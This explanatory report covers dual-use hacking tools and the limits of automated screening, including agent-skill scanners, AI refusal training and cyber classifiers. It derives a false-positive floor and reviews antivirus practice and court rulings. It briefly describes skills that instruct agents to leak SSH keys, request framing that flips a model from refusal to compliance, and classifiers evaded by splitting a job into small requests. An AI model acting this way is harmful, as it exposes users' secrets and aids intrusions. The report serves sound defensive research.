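# Dual-use security tools and the false-positive floor in automated AI safety screening

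## What are dual-use security tools, and which AI systems screen for them?

A dual-use security tool is a program or technique that works the same way whether someone is testing a computer system with its owner's permission or breaking into it. Examples include programs that map networks, guess passwords or control remote machines. Security professionals need these tools for their daily work, and criminals and spies use them too.

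Companies now run automated systems that check software and requests to AI models for signs of cyber misuse. This report calls these systems *screens* and the things they inspect *artifacts*. An artifact can be a program, a package of instructions for an AI agent, generated code, or the text of a request. A screen that blocks hacking tools will also block some of the people whose job is to use them. How often this happens depends a good deal on the information the screen receives.

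### Penetration testing and its tools

A penetration tester attacks a system to find out how an intruder could get in. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) defines the work in *CHECK penetration testing* as an attempt to breach some or all of a system's security "using the same tools and techniques as an adversary might".

NIST, the US standards institute, divided penetration testing into four phases in its 2008 guide to security testing. During planning, the tester and the client agree on rules and goals and get management's approval in writing before any testing begins. During discovery, the tester scans the network for machines and services and compares them with databases of known weaknesses. In the attack phase, the tester tries to exploit those weaknesses. Reporting runs alongside the other three phases and ends with a list of what needs fixing.

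Testers need attackers' tools for the attack phase. A vulnerability scanner can report only that a weakness may exist, while exploiting the weakness proves that it does. Most tests also look for combinations of flaws that together give more access than any single flaw would. For example, a password saved on one office computer may look trivial, but the tester may be able to log in to a server with it. To show this, the tester has to take the password and use it.

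Dual-use security tools include port scanners such as Nmap, which probe a machine's numbered network ports to find out which services respond. Metasploit is a framework with a library of ready-made exploits (programs that take advantage of a specific flaw) that the user can run against a chosen target. Mimikatz extracts Windows users' logins and passwords from the memory of a machine where the operator already has administrator rights. Cobalt Strike is a commercial product for controlling machines after a break-in and imitating what an advanced attacker would do next.

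Attackers use all of these tools. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint report on publicly available hacking tools*, which the cyber authorities of five countries wrote in 2018, lists skilled testers, hostile states, organised criminals and amateurs as users of the same programs. In 2011, intruders used Mimikatz against DigiNotar, a Dutch company that vouched for the identity of websites, and it filed for bankruptcy within a month. The NotPetya ransomware of 2017 used Mimikatz to spread between machines. Malpedia, a reference library on malware, lists reports of attacks involving Mimikatz from as late as October 2026.

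### The author, the user and the owner

Three parties matter in each case: the tool's author, the person who uses it, and the owner of the system they use it on. They may not know one another, and they may want different things.

Mimikatz shows that a tool's author and its users can have very different intentions, so the author's intent is no guide to a user's. According to the Center for Internet Security's *Mimikatz*, the researcher Benjamin Delpy wrote the program in 2007 to demonstrate a weakness in how Windows handles credentials, and published it to prove that Microsoft had to change its design. The same organisation describes an intruder who entered a local government's network through a supplier, ran Mimikatz to collect passwords, and left with files from the government's shared drives.

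Three questions therefore need separate answers: what the artifact does, what its user wants, and whether the target's owner agreed. Reading or running the code can show what the artifact does, at least in principle. But the user's aim is a fact about a person, and the owner's agreement, or *authorisation*, is a fact about a relationship between two parties. In professional work, that agreement is recorded in a document called the rules of engagement, which NIST (2008) describes as the detailed guidelines and constraints that the parties set before a test starts.

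Authorisation is separate from intent. Someone who probes a hospital's network without permission may be sincerely worried about its patients, while a dishonest employee of a testing firm may have a signed contract and plan to keep what he finds. Even careful testers can be mistaken about permission, so NIST tells those who receive a list of target addresses to first verify that the addresses belong to the client.

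People who classify software professionally have trouble separating what a program does from what people intend to do with it. MITRE (2020), the American non-profit behind ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, sorts software into two types. A "tool" is software that a defender, tester or adversary could use, while "malware" is software that somebody intends for malicious use. MITRE's *Mimikatz* (2017) labels the program a "tool" and lists more than fifty attacker groups that have used it. MITRE's *Cobalt Strike* (2017) labels that program "malware", although its makers sell it for simulating attacks and it uses Mimikatz for some functions. Both labels are defensible because a program can meet both definitions, and the definition of malware doesn't specify whose intention counts. Fortra, which sells Cobalt Strike, distinguishes instead between licensed and unlicensed copies. Its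 *Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike* reports that unauthorised copies fell by 80% over two years of seizures and takedowns. The licence concerns who obtained the program, which would be hard to infer from what the program does.

### What an agent skill contains

Much of the newest screening concerns software for AI agents, which are language models that can run commands and handle files on a computer. An *agent skill* is a folder that an agent loads to learn a task. Agent Skills' *Specification*, the official format, requires only one file, SKILL.md. The file opens with metadata, including the skill's name and a description of up to 1,024 characters that covers what the skill does and when to use it. The instructions follow in ordinary prose, with no restrictions on format.

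The author can add three standard folders: one for scripts the agent can run, one for reference documents, and one for other material such as templates. An optional, experimental field lists tools the agent may use without asking again.

Agents load a skill in stages. At startup, the agent reads only the name and description of every installed skill, about 100 tokens (word fragments) per skill. When a task seems to match a skill, the agent loads all of SKILL.md, and it opens scripts and other files only when needed. The description therefore strongly influences whether a skill runs, and the skill's author can write anything in it.

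In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gathered 31,132 distinct skills from two online marketplaces in December 2025 and found that 88.5% contained only instructions, with no code. Neither marketplace required a security review. The lack of code makes these skills harder to screen than ordinary programs. Liu and colleagues give the example of a skill that leaks secrets without any suspicious code, by telling the agent to summarise the user's SSH keys (credentials for logging in to remote machines) in its reply.

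Another example is a skill that collects stored passwords. It might be described as a password audit for Windows machines and have the agent run a script that writes the passwords saved by the browser and operating system to a file. A tester hired by a company could run the skill on a laptop named in the rules of engagement, and a thief could run it on a laptop he has broken into. The skill's files and the script's actions would be identical in both cases, but the users' intentions would differ, and only the tester would have the owner's consent.

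### Three kinds of screen

A *skill scanner* checks a skill before a marketplace publishes it or a user installs it. SkillScan, built by Liu and colleagues, first uses pattern rules to search the instructions and scripts for suspect strings, such as a command that asks for administrator rights or code that reads the settings where programs often keep their keys. Ready-made classifiers also look for hidden text, embedded passwords and attempts to manipulate the agent. If either method flags something, a language model reviews the skill's full instructions, scripts and metadata and returns a verdict with a confidence between 0 and 1. SkillScan requires a confidence of 0.6 to confirm an alarm but 0.8 to overturn one from the pattern rules, because its designers preferred a false alarm to a missed threat.

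The scanner thus has the entire artifact, including files that few users would open, but no information about who will install the skill, on whose machine, or under what agreement. Liu and colleagues concede that for security skills their system "cannot determine intent". They also designed SkillScan against authors who endanger the people installing their skills, whether through malice, carelessness or a hijacked account. The password skill falls outside that design because it does not harm the person who installs it. When the thief runs it, the victim is the laptop's owner, who never chose to install anything.

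A user can also skip the marketplace and ask a language model to write the script or explain how to write it. The screen is then the model's own *trained refusal*. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers usually train this refusal. They write a detailed policy and then train the model on examples derived from it, some from people and some synthetic. The model has only the conversation to work from, including the request, any attached files and any reason the user gives. It cannot independently check the user's employer or contract.

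Models can put too much weight on a user's stated reason for a request. Linder and colleagues gave three frontier models two requests to search a company's cloud storage with supplied credentials for files whose names suggested passwords, download them, and erase the activity logs. The requests differed only in their preamble, yet the models refused one and complied with the other. A single pair of prompts cannot show how common such reversals are, but it does show that a few sentences of framing can decide the outcome, and a thief can write the same sentences as a legitimate tester. Linder and colleagues conclude that nobody can, in general, reliably deduce a user's intent from the request alone, and they propose refusal policies based on the technical content instead.

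A *cyber classifier* is a separate model that monitors the traffic between the user and the main model and can block a request or an answer, under rules that each AI company sets for itself. Because it also checks answers, it can catch attack code produced by an innocent-looking request, but it has no record of where code runs after leaving the conversation. Attackers can also split a job into small, harmless-looking requests, which defeats any classifier that screens each request in isolation. Linder and colleagues cite GTG-1002, an espionage campaign in which state-sponsored attackers used the coding agent Claude Code, as a case where minor requests added up to a serious attack. Monitoring whole conversations or accounts would help with that, but it still wouldn't show whether a client had signed an authorization for the work.

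### Counting a screen's errors

A *false positive* is a legitimate artifact that a screen flags or blocks. Three rates measure how well a screen performs. The *false-positive rate* is the share of legitimate artifacts that the screen flags. *Recall* is the share of malicious artifacts that it flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged artifacts that are malicious.

Liu and colleagues tested SkillScan on 200 skills that two security researchers had labelled by hand. Of the 63 skills labelled vulnerable, SkillScan missed 11, and it wrongly flagged 8 of the others. "Vulnerable" here includes careless code as well as malicious code.

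| | Vulnerable | Not vulnerable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 52 | 8 | 60 |
| Passed | 11 | 129 | 140 |
| Total | 63 | 137 | 200 |

Recall is 82.5% (52 of 63), precision is 86.7% (52 of 60), and the false-positive rate is 5.8% (8 of 137).

Papers often report precision but not the false-positive rate, and readers confuse the two. A precision of 86.7% means that 13.3% of the alarms were false, but the scanner flagged only about 5.8% of legitimate skills. Mistaking a low false-positive rate for high precision is more dangerous, because precision also depends on how common bad artifacts are. In this sample, nearly a third were bad. Suppose the same scanner, with the same recall and false-positive rate, checks 10,000 skills of which only 100 are bad. It will catch about 83 of those and flag about 578 of the 9,900 good ones. Precision drops to roughly 12%, so about seven in eight alarms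 are false.

The false-positive rate depends on the screen's design. With pattern rules alone, SkillScan had a recall of 91.2% and a precision of 71.4%, which implies a false-positive rate of about 17%. Adding a language model, which can take context into account, cut that rate by about two thirds but lowered recall by nearly nine points. A false-positive rate is therefore hard to interpret without the recall. An average over all legitimate skills can also hide how often security tools are flagged, because most of those skills have nothing to do with security. Four of SkillScan's eight false positives were legitimate security tools.

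The labels are also somewhat uncertain. The two researchers spent 15 to 30 minutes on each skill and at first disagreed about 34 of the 200, mostly where the code could be either a legitimate function or an attack. They read the same files as the scanner, so their labels reflect what a skill contains, not how anyone later used it.

For the password skill, the unit to count is therefore the installation, not the folder, because the tester's installation is legitimate and the thief's is malicious. A screen that examines only the folder must give both the same verdict, so it either blocks the tester or lets the thief through. The idea of a floor under the false-positive rate comes from this constraint.

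## Why would the false-positive rate have a floor?

A screen that sees only the password skill's folder must block the skill at the same rate for testers and thieves. Its designers can choose that rate, but they cannot make it higher for thieves. Blocking the skill at random would not change this, since a coin toss would stop half of each group.

A single artifact shared by malicious and legitimate work is enough to show that no such screen can be perfect. To work out an error rate, we also need to know how many cases of each kind look like the other.

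### Deriving the bound

Suppose that a share *a* of malicious cases and a share *b* of legitimate cases lie in an overlap, where nothing in the artifact helps to tell the two apart. Suppose also that the screen makes no errors outside the overlap. Real screens do worse, so no screen with the same information could avoid the errors that remain.

Inside the overlap, the designers' only choice is what fraction *f* of cases to flag, and that fraction is the same for malicious and legitimate cases. The screen therefore catches all the malicious cases outside the overlap and a fraction *f* of those inside it, which gives a recall *r* of

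r = (1 − a) + a·f

To reach a chosen recall, the screen must flag the fraction f = (r − 1 + a)/a of the overlap. It then also flags that fraction of the legitimate cases there, so

false-positive rate ≥ b(r − 1 + a)/a

This holds for any recall above 1 − a. At lower recall the screen can leave the overlap alone, and the floor is zero.

Suppose a marketplace has 100,000 skills, of which 0.5%, or 500, are malicious. Let *a* be 0.3 and *b* be 0.05, so the overlap contains 150 malicious skills and 4,975 legitimate ones. The best possible screen would perform as follows.

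| Recall | Lowest false-positive rate | Malicious skills caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0% | 350 | 0 | 100% |
| 80% | 1.7% | 400 | 1,658 | 19% |
| 90% | 3.3% | 450 | 3,317 | 12% |
| 100% | 5% | 500 | 4,975 | 9% |

The screener can detect the first 350 malicious skills, or 70% of them, without any false alarms. Raising recall to 90% detects 100 more but adds about 3,300 false alarms, or about 33 for each extra detection. Adjusting the threshold cannot improve this ratio because there are about 33 legitimate skills for every malicious one in the overlap, where the screener cannot tell them apart.

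The 3.3% false-positive rate is an average over all legitimate skills. At 90% recall, the screen blocks two thirds of the legitimate skills in the overlap, so a penetration tester whose tools are all in the overlap would face a false-positive rate of 67%.

The formula treats the overlap as evenly mixed, but a real one would include some artifacts that mostly criminals use and others that mostly testers use. A screen that could distinguish them could flag the mostly criminal ones first and have a lower false-positive rate than the table shows at 80% or 90% recall. At 100% recall this advantage disappears because the screen has to flag everything in the overlap, so the floor is *b* regardless of the mixture.

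### Rare attacks and the base-rate problem

The proportion of malicious cases does not appear in the formula, but it strongly affects precision. Ignoring it when interpreting an alarm is the *base-rate fallacy*. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through the consequences for systems that monitor computer networks for break-ins. He imagined a small network that each day produces a million log records and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so only one record in 50,000 is evidence of an attack.

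Even if the detector catches every intrusion and wrongly flags only one innocent record in 100,000, only about two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, that share falls to about 2%. Recall matters much less, since cutting it from 100% to 70% at the lower false-alarm rate reduces precision only from 66% to 58%. Axelsson worried that the person on duty would learn to ignore a system with too many false alarms. He had no experiments on security staff, but research on operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most would stop trusting a device well before half its alarms were false.

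His argument does not depend on overlap and applies equally to false alarms caused by sloppy programming, so a low base rate cannot create a floor. The base rate only determines how many false alarms someone has to read for each real one.

Malicious agent skills do seem to be rare. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, ran suspicious skills from two registries in isolated test environments and confirmed 157 malicious ones among 98,380, or 0.16%. They regard this as a lower bound, since some skills may wait for a trigger that the tests never supplied. Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *ClawHub Security Signals*, studied 67,453 skills on ClawHub, the registry for the OpenClaw agent. The registry's automated review had labelled 206 of them malicious, or 0.3%. At a base rate of 0.16%, the hypothetical screen with 90% recall would catch 144 malicious skills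 in 100,000 and raise about 3,300 false alarms, so its precision would fall from 12% to about 4%.

Base rates can also make comparisons between scanners misleading. Liu, Chen and colleagues report a precision of 99.6% for their own method, measured on a sample in which half the skills were malicious, and at most 1.1% for a scanner that only matches patterns in the files. Flagging every skill in that sample would have given a precision of 50%, so the 1.1% must come from a population where malicious skills are much rarer. Running the skills probably helps a great deal, but comparing these two percentages cannot show how much.

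### What moves the floor

A screen that flags nothing has no false positives, so the false-positive rate has a floor only at a given recall. In *MaliciousSkillBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that one scanner, run without its language model, flagged only 0.6% of benign skills but caught none of the malicious ones.

New information can lower the floor by separating legitimate cases in the overlap from malicious ones. Koc and colleagues write that trust in a skill is "not an inherent property of the code itself" and depends on its declared purpose, the authority it requests and the setting in which the agent runs. In 50 of their 206 malicious verdicts, none of the registry's three scanners had flagged the skill, and the review relied on the skill's origin, its metadata and the context available to moderators. For dual-use tools, the obvious missing fact is whether the use is authorised.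 Suppose the hypothetical marketplace could verify a client's consent for four fifths of the legitimate cases in the overlap, and no thief could fake it. Then *b* would drop from 5% to 1%, and the floor at 90% recall would drop from 3.3% to 0.7%.

The floor also depends on how "malicious" is defined. Koc and colleagues describe a browser-automation skill that openly promotes ways around CAPTCHAs (the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots) and other bot detection. The registry labelled it malicious, although it may not harm the person who installs it. If "malicious" meant only "harmful to the person who installs it", blocking this skill could be a false positive, but under the registry's broader policy it is a correct decision. A registry could even eliminate false positives for password-dumping tools by declaring them all malicious, but security testers would still be unable to get those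 tools from it.

### Avoidable errors and undecidable programs

A false positive is *avoidable* if a better screen could have passed the artifact using the same information and without losing recall. The floor consists of the unavoidable false positives. *SkillGate* (2026) uses "floor" differently, describing a "structural FPR floor" in scanners that flag harmless files because they contain security vocabulary. That is a limit of keyword matching, and a screen that understood the sentences could often get below it.

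An error that keeps recurring may still be avoidable. *Getting Passive Aggressive About False Positives* (2020) describes 58 harmless files that a commercial detector of malicious macros (small programs inside office documents) regularly flagged through several versions of its model. Raising the threshold enough to clear them would have meant passing almost every file. That floor applied to one model's scores, and another model given the same files might have separated the harmless ones from the malicious ones.

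An older impossibility result in computer science concerns what programs do. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, defined a virus as a program that infects other programs, and proved that no procedure can identify every virus without error. His proof supposes that such a procedure exists and then constructs a program that runs the procedure on itself. The program infects others if the procedure classifies it as "not a virus" and does nothing if the procedure classifies it as "virus", so the procedure is wrong either way. Rice's theorem, from 1953, is much more general and shows that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, any non-trivial question about what the program computes.

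These results show that every detector makes a mistake on some program, but not how often such programs occur. Designers can also choose which way a detector errs, for instance by making it flag everything it fails to analyse. Cohen pointed out that some detection scheme exists for any particular virus. Evans (2017) concludes in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless", because engineers can change the problem and look for methods that work well in practice.

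Even if undecidability were no obstacle and a screen could predict everything a program would do on any machine, it still could not determine which laptop's owner had agreed to the password skill. Perfect prediction would remove the errors caused by hidden or obscure code, but it would not reduce the overlap between authorised and unauthorised use.

Cohen came close to this point in the same text when he considered detecting viruses by their behaviour and observed that the system services they use "are legitimate in legitimate uses". By his definition, a compiler (a program that turns source code into a working program) counts as a virus when it compiles a new version of itself. A flawless virus detector would correctly flag that behaviour, but blocking the compiler would still be a mistake.

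A filter can also fail because it has too little computing power. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under a cryptographic assumption, that for some specially constructed language models, no prompt filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish harmful prompts from innocent ones. A filter with enough time could tell those prompts apart, but no amount of computation can establish that a client consented if the file doesn't contain that information.

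### How large is the overlap?

The derivation is arithmetic, so the argument's weak premise is that the overlap is large. The 30% and 5% above are invented, and the 5% affects the floor far more. If every malicious case lay in the overlap, the floor at 90% recall would rise only from 3.3% to 4.5%. If *b* were 0.5% instead of 5%, the floor would be 0.33%, and an ideal screen would produce fewer false alarms than correct detections.

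Wang and colleagues combined public collections of agent skills and found that only 34 of 7,539 distinct malicious contents (0.45%) also carried a benign label somewhere. This suggests a very small overlap, but the comparison was unlikely to detect overlap from dual-use skills, because the benchmark excludes skills labelled only as dual-use from both its malicious and benign classes. It also labels files rather than uses, so a skill used by a hundred testers and one thief would normally have one label. Some conflicting labels may be mistakes. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) traced 65 apparent misses by scanners to six skills labelled malicious in which the researchers could find no malicious payload.

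Leaving out doubtful cases makes sense for researchers who need reliable labels, and they did it long before agent skills existed. *Towards a Fair Comparison and Realistic Evaluation Framework of Android Malware Detectors* (2022) uses the term "greyware" for apps on which antivirus programs disagree too much for a confident label. Some newer datasets deliberately include a fixed amount of ambiguity. For *Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026), three security experts chose 150 requests to language models, of which 50 were benign, 50 ambiguous and 50 high-risk. They kept a request only if all three agreed that it fit its group. The set is useful for testing how models handle ambiguity, but it can't be used to estimate how common ambiguous requests are, because the researchers chose the one-third share.

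A good screen provides better evidence, because the floor can be no higher than the screen's false-positive rate on the same cases at the same recall. In *SkillSieve* (2026), a scanner caught all 55 malicious skills in a test set and, at an intermediate stage, wrongly flagged 28 of 335 benign ones, so the floor for that set is at most 8.4%. A lower limit may mean only that the test was easy. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) reports no false positives on 270 benign skills, but the researchers had generated those skills to be free of malicious behaviour, and the paper acknowledges that skills from real installations would be a harder test.

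The registry study by Liu, Chen and colleagues allows rough guesses at both shares. Of their 157 malicious skills, 115 (73%) did things that a reader could not have inferred from the public description. An honest security tool has little reason to hide what it does, so a screen that compared descriptions with behaviour might separate most of these skills from honest tools, which would leave *a* at no more than about 27%. This guess depends heavily on one publisher, who produced more than half of the malicious skills.

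One estimate of *b* comes from the 605 skills that behaved suspiciously when the researchers ran them but turned out not to be malicious. Most were harmless tools with security functions, such as penetration-testing utilities and password managers. They make up about 0.6% of the registries. If that were the true value of *b*, with the other numbers in the example unchanged, an ideal screen would raise about 400 false alarms for its 450 catches, and its precision would be 53% instead of 12%. The true value could be higher, because the researchers ran only skills that had already matched a suspicious pattern, for at most 60 seconds at a time, and may have missed some. It could also be lower, because they were able to tell these tools from the malicious skills by asking whether a skill worked against the person who installed it. They did not study whether that person was working against somebody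 else.

The answer to that question determines how large the overlap is for dual-use tools, and finding it would take data on uses instead of files. Testing firms could supply a sample of the tools and requests from jobs with a signed agreement, and investigators of break-ins could supply a sample of what intruders used. The samples could come from different places because *a* is a share of malicious uses only and *b* is a share of legitimate uses only. Researchers would then look for artifacts that appear in both samples, or that do the same thing under different names. They could also have reviewers judge the artifacts alone, and later with the contracts, which a screen of artifacts lacks, and measure how many false alarms disappear at the same recall.

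The false-positive floor is closely related to the *Bayes error*, the lowest overall error rate that any classifier could achieve on a given population. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) shows how to estimate the Bayes error without building a classifier. The method uses *soft labels*, which here would be the probability that each case is malicious, given the information available to the screen. The estimate is the average probability that the likelier answer is wrong.

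In the hypothetical marketplace, a skill in the overlap has a 2.9% chance of being malicious, so the screen with the fewest errors labels every skill there "legitimate". The Bayes error is only 0.15% because this screen lets all 150 malicious skills in the overlap through. For security work, the soft labels themselves would be more useful than the Bayes error. One could use them to rank all cases by suspicion, flag from the top until the expected recall reached 90%, and add up the expected false alarms.

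Accurate soft labels are hard to get, however. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) warns that subjective human judgments and biased answers from language models can distort the estimate. A reviewer who gives the password skill a 50% chance of being malicious is mostly expressing uncertainty, but the estimate requires the share of its installations that were malicious. That share would also change over time, since thieves who learn which tools a screen blocks can switch to the ones that testers use.

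## How has antivirus software handled hacking tools?

Antivirus companies have had to judge programs like the password skill since the 1990s. Several of the largest now use a third verdict, between clean and malicious, which leaves much of the decision to whoever runs the machine.

### From SATAN to Mimikatz

In April 1995, Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, a free program that probed the machines on a network for known weaknesses and listed any it found. Administrators could use the list to fix the weaknesses, but intruders could also use it to break in. The US Department of Energy's computer incident team responded with Courtney, a program that monitored network traffic and warned when somebody seemed to be running SATAN. Courtney could not distinguish friendly scans from hostile ones, but the administrator who read its warning would usually know whether a colleague had planned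 a scan.

Back Orifice 2000 caused a sharper dispute. The hacker group Cult of the Dead Cow released it in July 1999 at DEF CON, a hackers' conference in Las Vegas. It let its operator control a Windows computer remotely and could run without the person at the keyboard noticing. Antivirus companies quickly added it to their lists of malicious programs. The group replied that administrators already paid for products that did the same job, such as Microsoft's own Systems Management Server. The source code was public and everyone knew what the program did, so Cohen's proof of undecidability played no part in the argument. The group's reputation and intruders' use of an earlier version gave the vendors grounds for suspicion, but neither was a property of the code.

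Antivirus products have also flagged tools with more respectable histories. They have flagged netcat, a small utility from 1995 that sends and receives data over network connections, because it can also give an intruder a remote command line. Mark Russinovich wrote PsExec, which Microsoft now distributes, to run commands on other Windows machines. He warns in its documentation that some scanners report a "remote admin" virus, and explains that the program is clean but that viruses have used it. Rapid7 tells users to turn off their antivirus software before installing its Metasploit framework because the exploits it contains trigger alerts. Microsoft's antivirus has a specific label for Mimikatz, HackTool:Win32/Mimikatz.

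### A category between clean and malicious

Kaspersky, the Russian antivirus company, uses the word *riskware* for legitimate programs that can do damage in the wrong hands. These include remote-administration tools, password utilities, downloaders and several kinds of server. One of the company's examples is WinVNC, which lets an administrator view and control another computer's screen. Kaspersky's analysts have also recorded cases of people secretly installing WinVNC to take over a stranger's computer.

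A program's location can sometimes indicate whether it is being misused. Malicious programs often install the chat program mIRC for their own use, usually in the Windows folder. Kaspersky therefore treats a copy found there as an almost certain sign of infection, even though the program may be the same one that millions of people use to chat.

Kaspersky leaves riskware detection off by default because it thinks users should decide for themselves whether to use it. If a user turns it on, the antivirus shows a notice but doesn't block the program. According to Kaspersky's *Not-a-Virus*, the notice has a yellow frame and states the program's function, such as remote administration, without using the word "riskware". Kaspersky advises users to keep a program they installed on purpose and probably delete one they didn't. The decision is effectively left to the user because the antivirus can't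 tell from the file whether the installation was intentional.

If riskware starts to download malicious components, Kaspersky reclassifies it as a Trojan (malware disguised as something harmless) and blocks it whatever settings the owner has chosen. It does the same to advertising software that installs itself without telling the user. Both rules rely on behaviour that antivirus software can detect.

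Microsoft classifies software differently, with seven categories of *potentially unwanted application*, including software that displays advertisements, bundles other companies' programs or tries to evade security products. Microsoft does not count these as malware, and it tells Windows users that the system can warn them about such a program and let them decide whether to install it. File-sharing and cryptocurrency-mining programs count as potentially unwanted only on company computers, so a file's classification can depend on where it is used.

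Microsoft, however, classifies hacktools as malware, which its antivirus tries to block. It defines a hacktool as a tool "that can be used to gain unauthorized access to your device". This definition depends on what a tool can do, so it covers Mimikatz whether a penetration tester or a thief has the copy. Because hacktools count as malware, Microsoft's middle category is more useful to advertisers than to penetration testers. In an older text, reproduced in Ink's forum post *MPC*, Microsoft conceded that software can't always determine automatically which programs a person wants to keep.

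Other vendors sort hacking tools differently. F-Secure, a Finnish company, classes "hack-tools" as potentially unwanted applications and automatically removes only files it considers harmful. Trend Micro calls one remote-administration program potentially unwanted (*PUA.Win32.RemoteAdmin.AA*), while Kaspersky calls it "not-a-virus" and the Slovak company ESET calls it "potentially unsafe". These three labels mean much the same thing. But Nebre, a Trend Micro analyst, labelled another file "Hacking Tool", while Kaspersky labelled it only "RemoteAdmin". Both labels may be accurate, since "RemoteAdmin" describes what the program does and "Hacking Tool" describes what people do with it.

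Agreement among vendors is weaker evidence than it looks, because vendors can rely on each other's detections. One of Microsoft's seven categories, "poor industry reputation", covers software that other trusted security companies already detect. If one vendor mislabels a tool and another adopts the label, a third will see two detections based on one judgement.

### Disputed labels in American courts

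Software companies have sued over such labels. In the United States, antivirus vendors have defended themselves with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which protects suppliers of tools that block material the supplier or user considers obscene, violent, harassing "or otherwise objectionable".

The company Zango offered free videos, games and music to people who installed its software and accepted advertisements while they browsed. Kaspersky's product classified the software as adware. Zango complained that the product blocked installation even when a user clicked "Allow", while rival antivirus products only warned users. In *Zango, Inc. v. Kaspersky Lab, Inc.* (2009), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld Kaspersky's immunity. The judges said it did not matter whether users could override the block, reasoning that a dissatisfied customer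 could uninstall Kaspersky's product and buy a less restrictive one.

The judges did not decide whether Zango's software deserved its label, because Zango had failed to argue in time that the software was not "objectionable". That left open how much discretion a vendor has. Judge Raymond Fisher agreed with the result but worried that a vendor could covertly block its competitors' products, and that its users would not know they had a reason to switch.

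A case of roughly that kind began seven years later, on 5 October 2016, when Malwarebytes changed its criteria for "potentially unwanted programs" and its products began to quarantine two programs from a direct competitor, Enigma Software. Enigma sued two days later. According to its complaint, as the Northern District of California summarises it in *Enigma Software Group USA LLC v. Malwarebytes Inc*, a user could restore an Enigma program by hand, but Malwarebytes would quarantine it again at the next launch. That December, Enigma offered its customers an installer that disabled Malwarebytes' products, and Malwarebytes began to block Enigma's websites as "malicious".

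The trial court relied on *Zango* and dismissed the case. The Ninth Circuit revived it by two votes to one in *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc.* (2019), holding that the immunity does not cover software that a vendor finds objectionable for anticompetitive reasons. Malwarebytes said it had legitimate reasons for the change. The court did not decide whether that was true and ruled only that Enigma's allegations were sufficient for the case to continue.

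The next dispute was about whether these labels could be false. The trial court thought they were opinions, which federal false advertising law does not cover. In *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc.* (2023), the Ninth Circuit held, again by two votes to one, that a security company makes a factual claim when it calls a competitor's program "malicious" or a "threat", because customers will understand that it has identified malware. The court found the term "potentially unwanted program" too vague to be a factual claim.

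The majority defined malware as software created to gain unauthorised access to a computer for a nefarious purpose, and saw no compelling reason why that could not be determined objectively. Judge Patrick Bumatay dissented because he thought the labels described a spectrum of features with no verifiable line. He expected the ruling to make security companies afraid of classifying anything as malware.

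For consumer products like Enigma's, the majority may be right, since an investigator could check whether the programs damage anyone's computer. Dual-use tools are a harder case. The majority's definition of malware depends on the author's intent, and Delpy wrote Mimikatz to expose a weakness in Windows. Mimikatz might therefore not meet that definition, even though Microsoft lists hacktools as malware.

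In June 2024, the trial court allowed the false-advertising claim to proceed. Malwarebytes had displayed its warnings in a free trial next to an "Upgrade Now" button, and the judge accepted that this placement could make them advertising. The law professor Eric Goldman, who objected to this reasoning, predicts in *This Case Keeps Wrecking Internet Law* that most security vendors will never again put a warning label on another vendor's product, even when the product deserves one.

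That prediction concerns competitors, and the effect on hacking tools is probably smaller. Goldman notes that companies that do not compete with the vendor may have no right to sue under the false-advertising law, and the developer of a free tool would seldom qualify. These *Enigma* rulings all came before any trial, when judges must assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so they did not establish that any label was false. None of them concerned a tool for breaking into computers. They did give vendors a legal reason to prefer the vaguer label, but that may not be enough if the product still treats the program as malware, as Enigma alleged Malwarebytes did by default.

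### Cobalt Strike and the missing licence

Fortra, which makes Cobalt Strike, sells it to professionals and vets the buyers. Criminals have mostly used *cracked* copies, which are stolen older versions with the licence check removed. These do everything the paid product does, so a screen for dangerous capabilities would flag both.

In 2022, Google used the version of Cobalt Strike to tell cracked copies from licensed ones. Help Net Security's *Google seeks to make Cobalt Strike useless to attackers* describes how Google's researchers collected every cracked version they could find, 34 in total, and identified components distinctive of each. They turned these into 165 YARA rules, which are patterns for recognising files, and published them for other security companies to use. The rules deliberately ignore the current version, which paying customers have. Cracked copies tend to be older because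 they are hard to upgrade.

The rules thus use the version as evidence of a licence, and the licence as evidence that Fortra checked the buyer. Each step can fail. A paying customer who has not updated will set off the rules, though updating usually solves this. An attacker with a stolen copy of the current version will not set them off, and neither will a vetted customer who attacks somebody without permission. Still, the version is visible in the file, so a screen that checks for it can separate many criminal uses from professional ones without any information about the user, even though the two programs can do the same things.

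On 31 March 2023, a federal court in New York allowed Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, an organisation through which health companies share security information, to disrupt the servers from which criminals controlled cracked copies of the tool. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) links these copies to more than 68 ransomware attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries. Under the order, the three organisations could notify internet providers and national response teams, who helped take the servers offline. The action also included copyright claims over altered Microsoft and Fortra code. Copyright suited the problem well because it distinguishes pirated copies from licensed ones without requiring anyone to declare the tool itself malicious.

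Police forces then acted against the malicious use of Cobalt Strike. The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says* reports that an international operation led by Britain's National Crime Agency identified 690 internet addresses in 27 countries, and that providers took down 593 of them. ITPro's *Hundreds of Cobalt Strike servers have been taken offline* adds that the police also targeted older versions. Fortra says that more than 200 domains have been seized, and that servers now stay online for less than a week after detection in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide.

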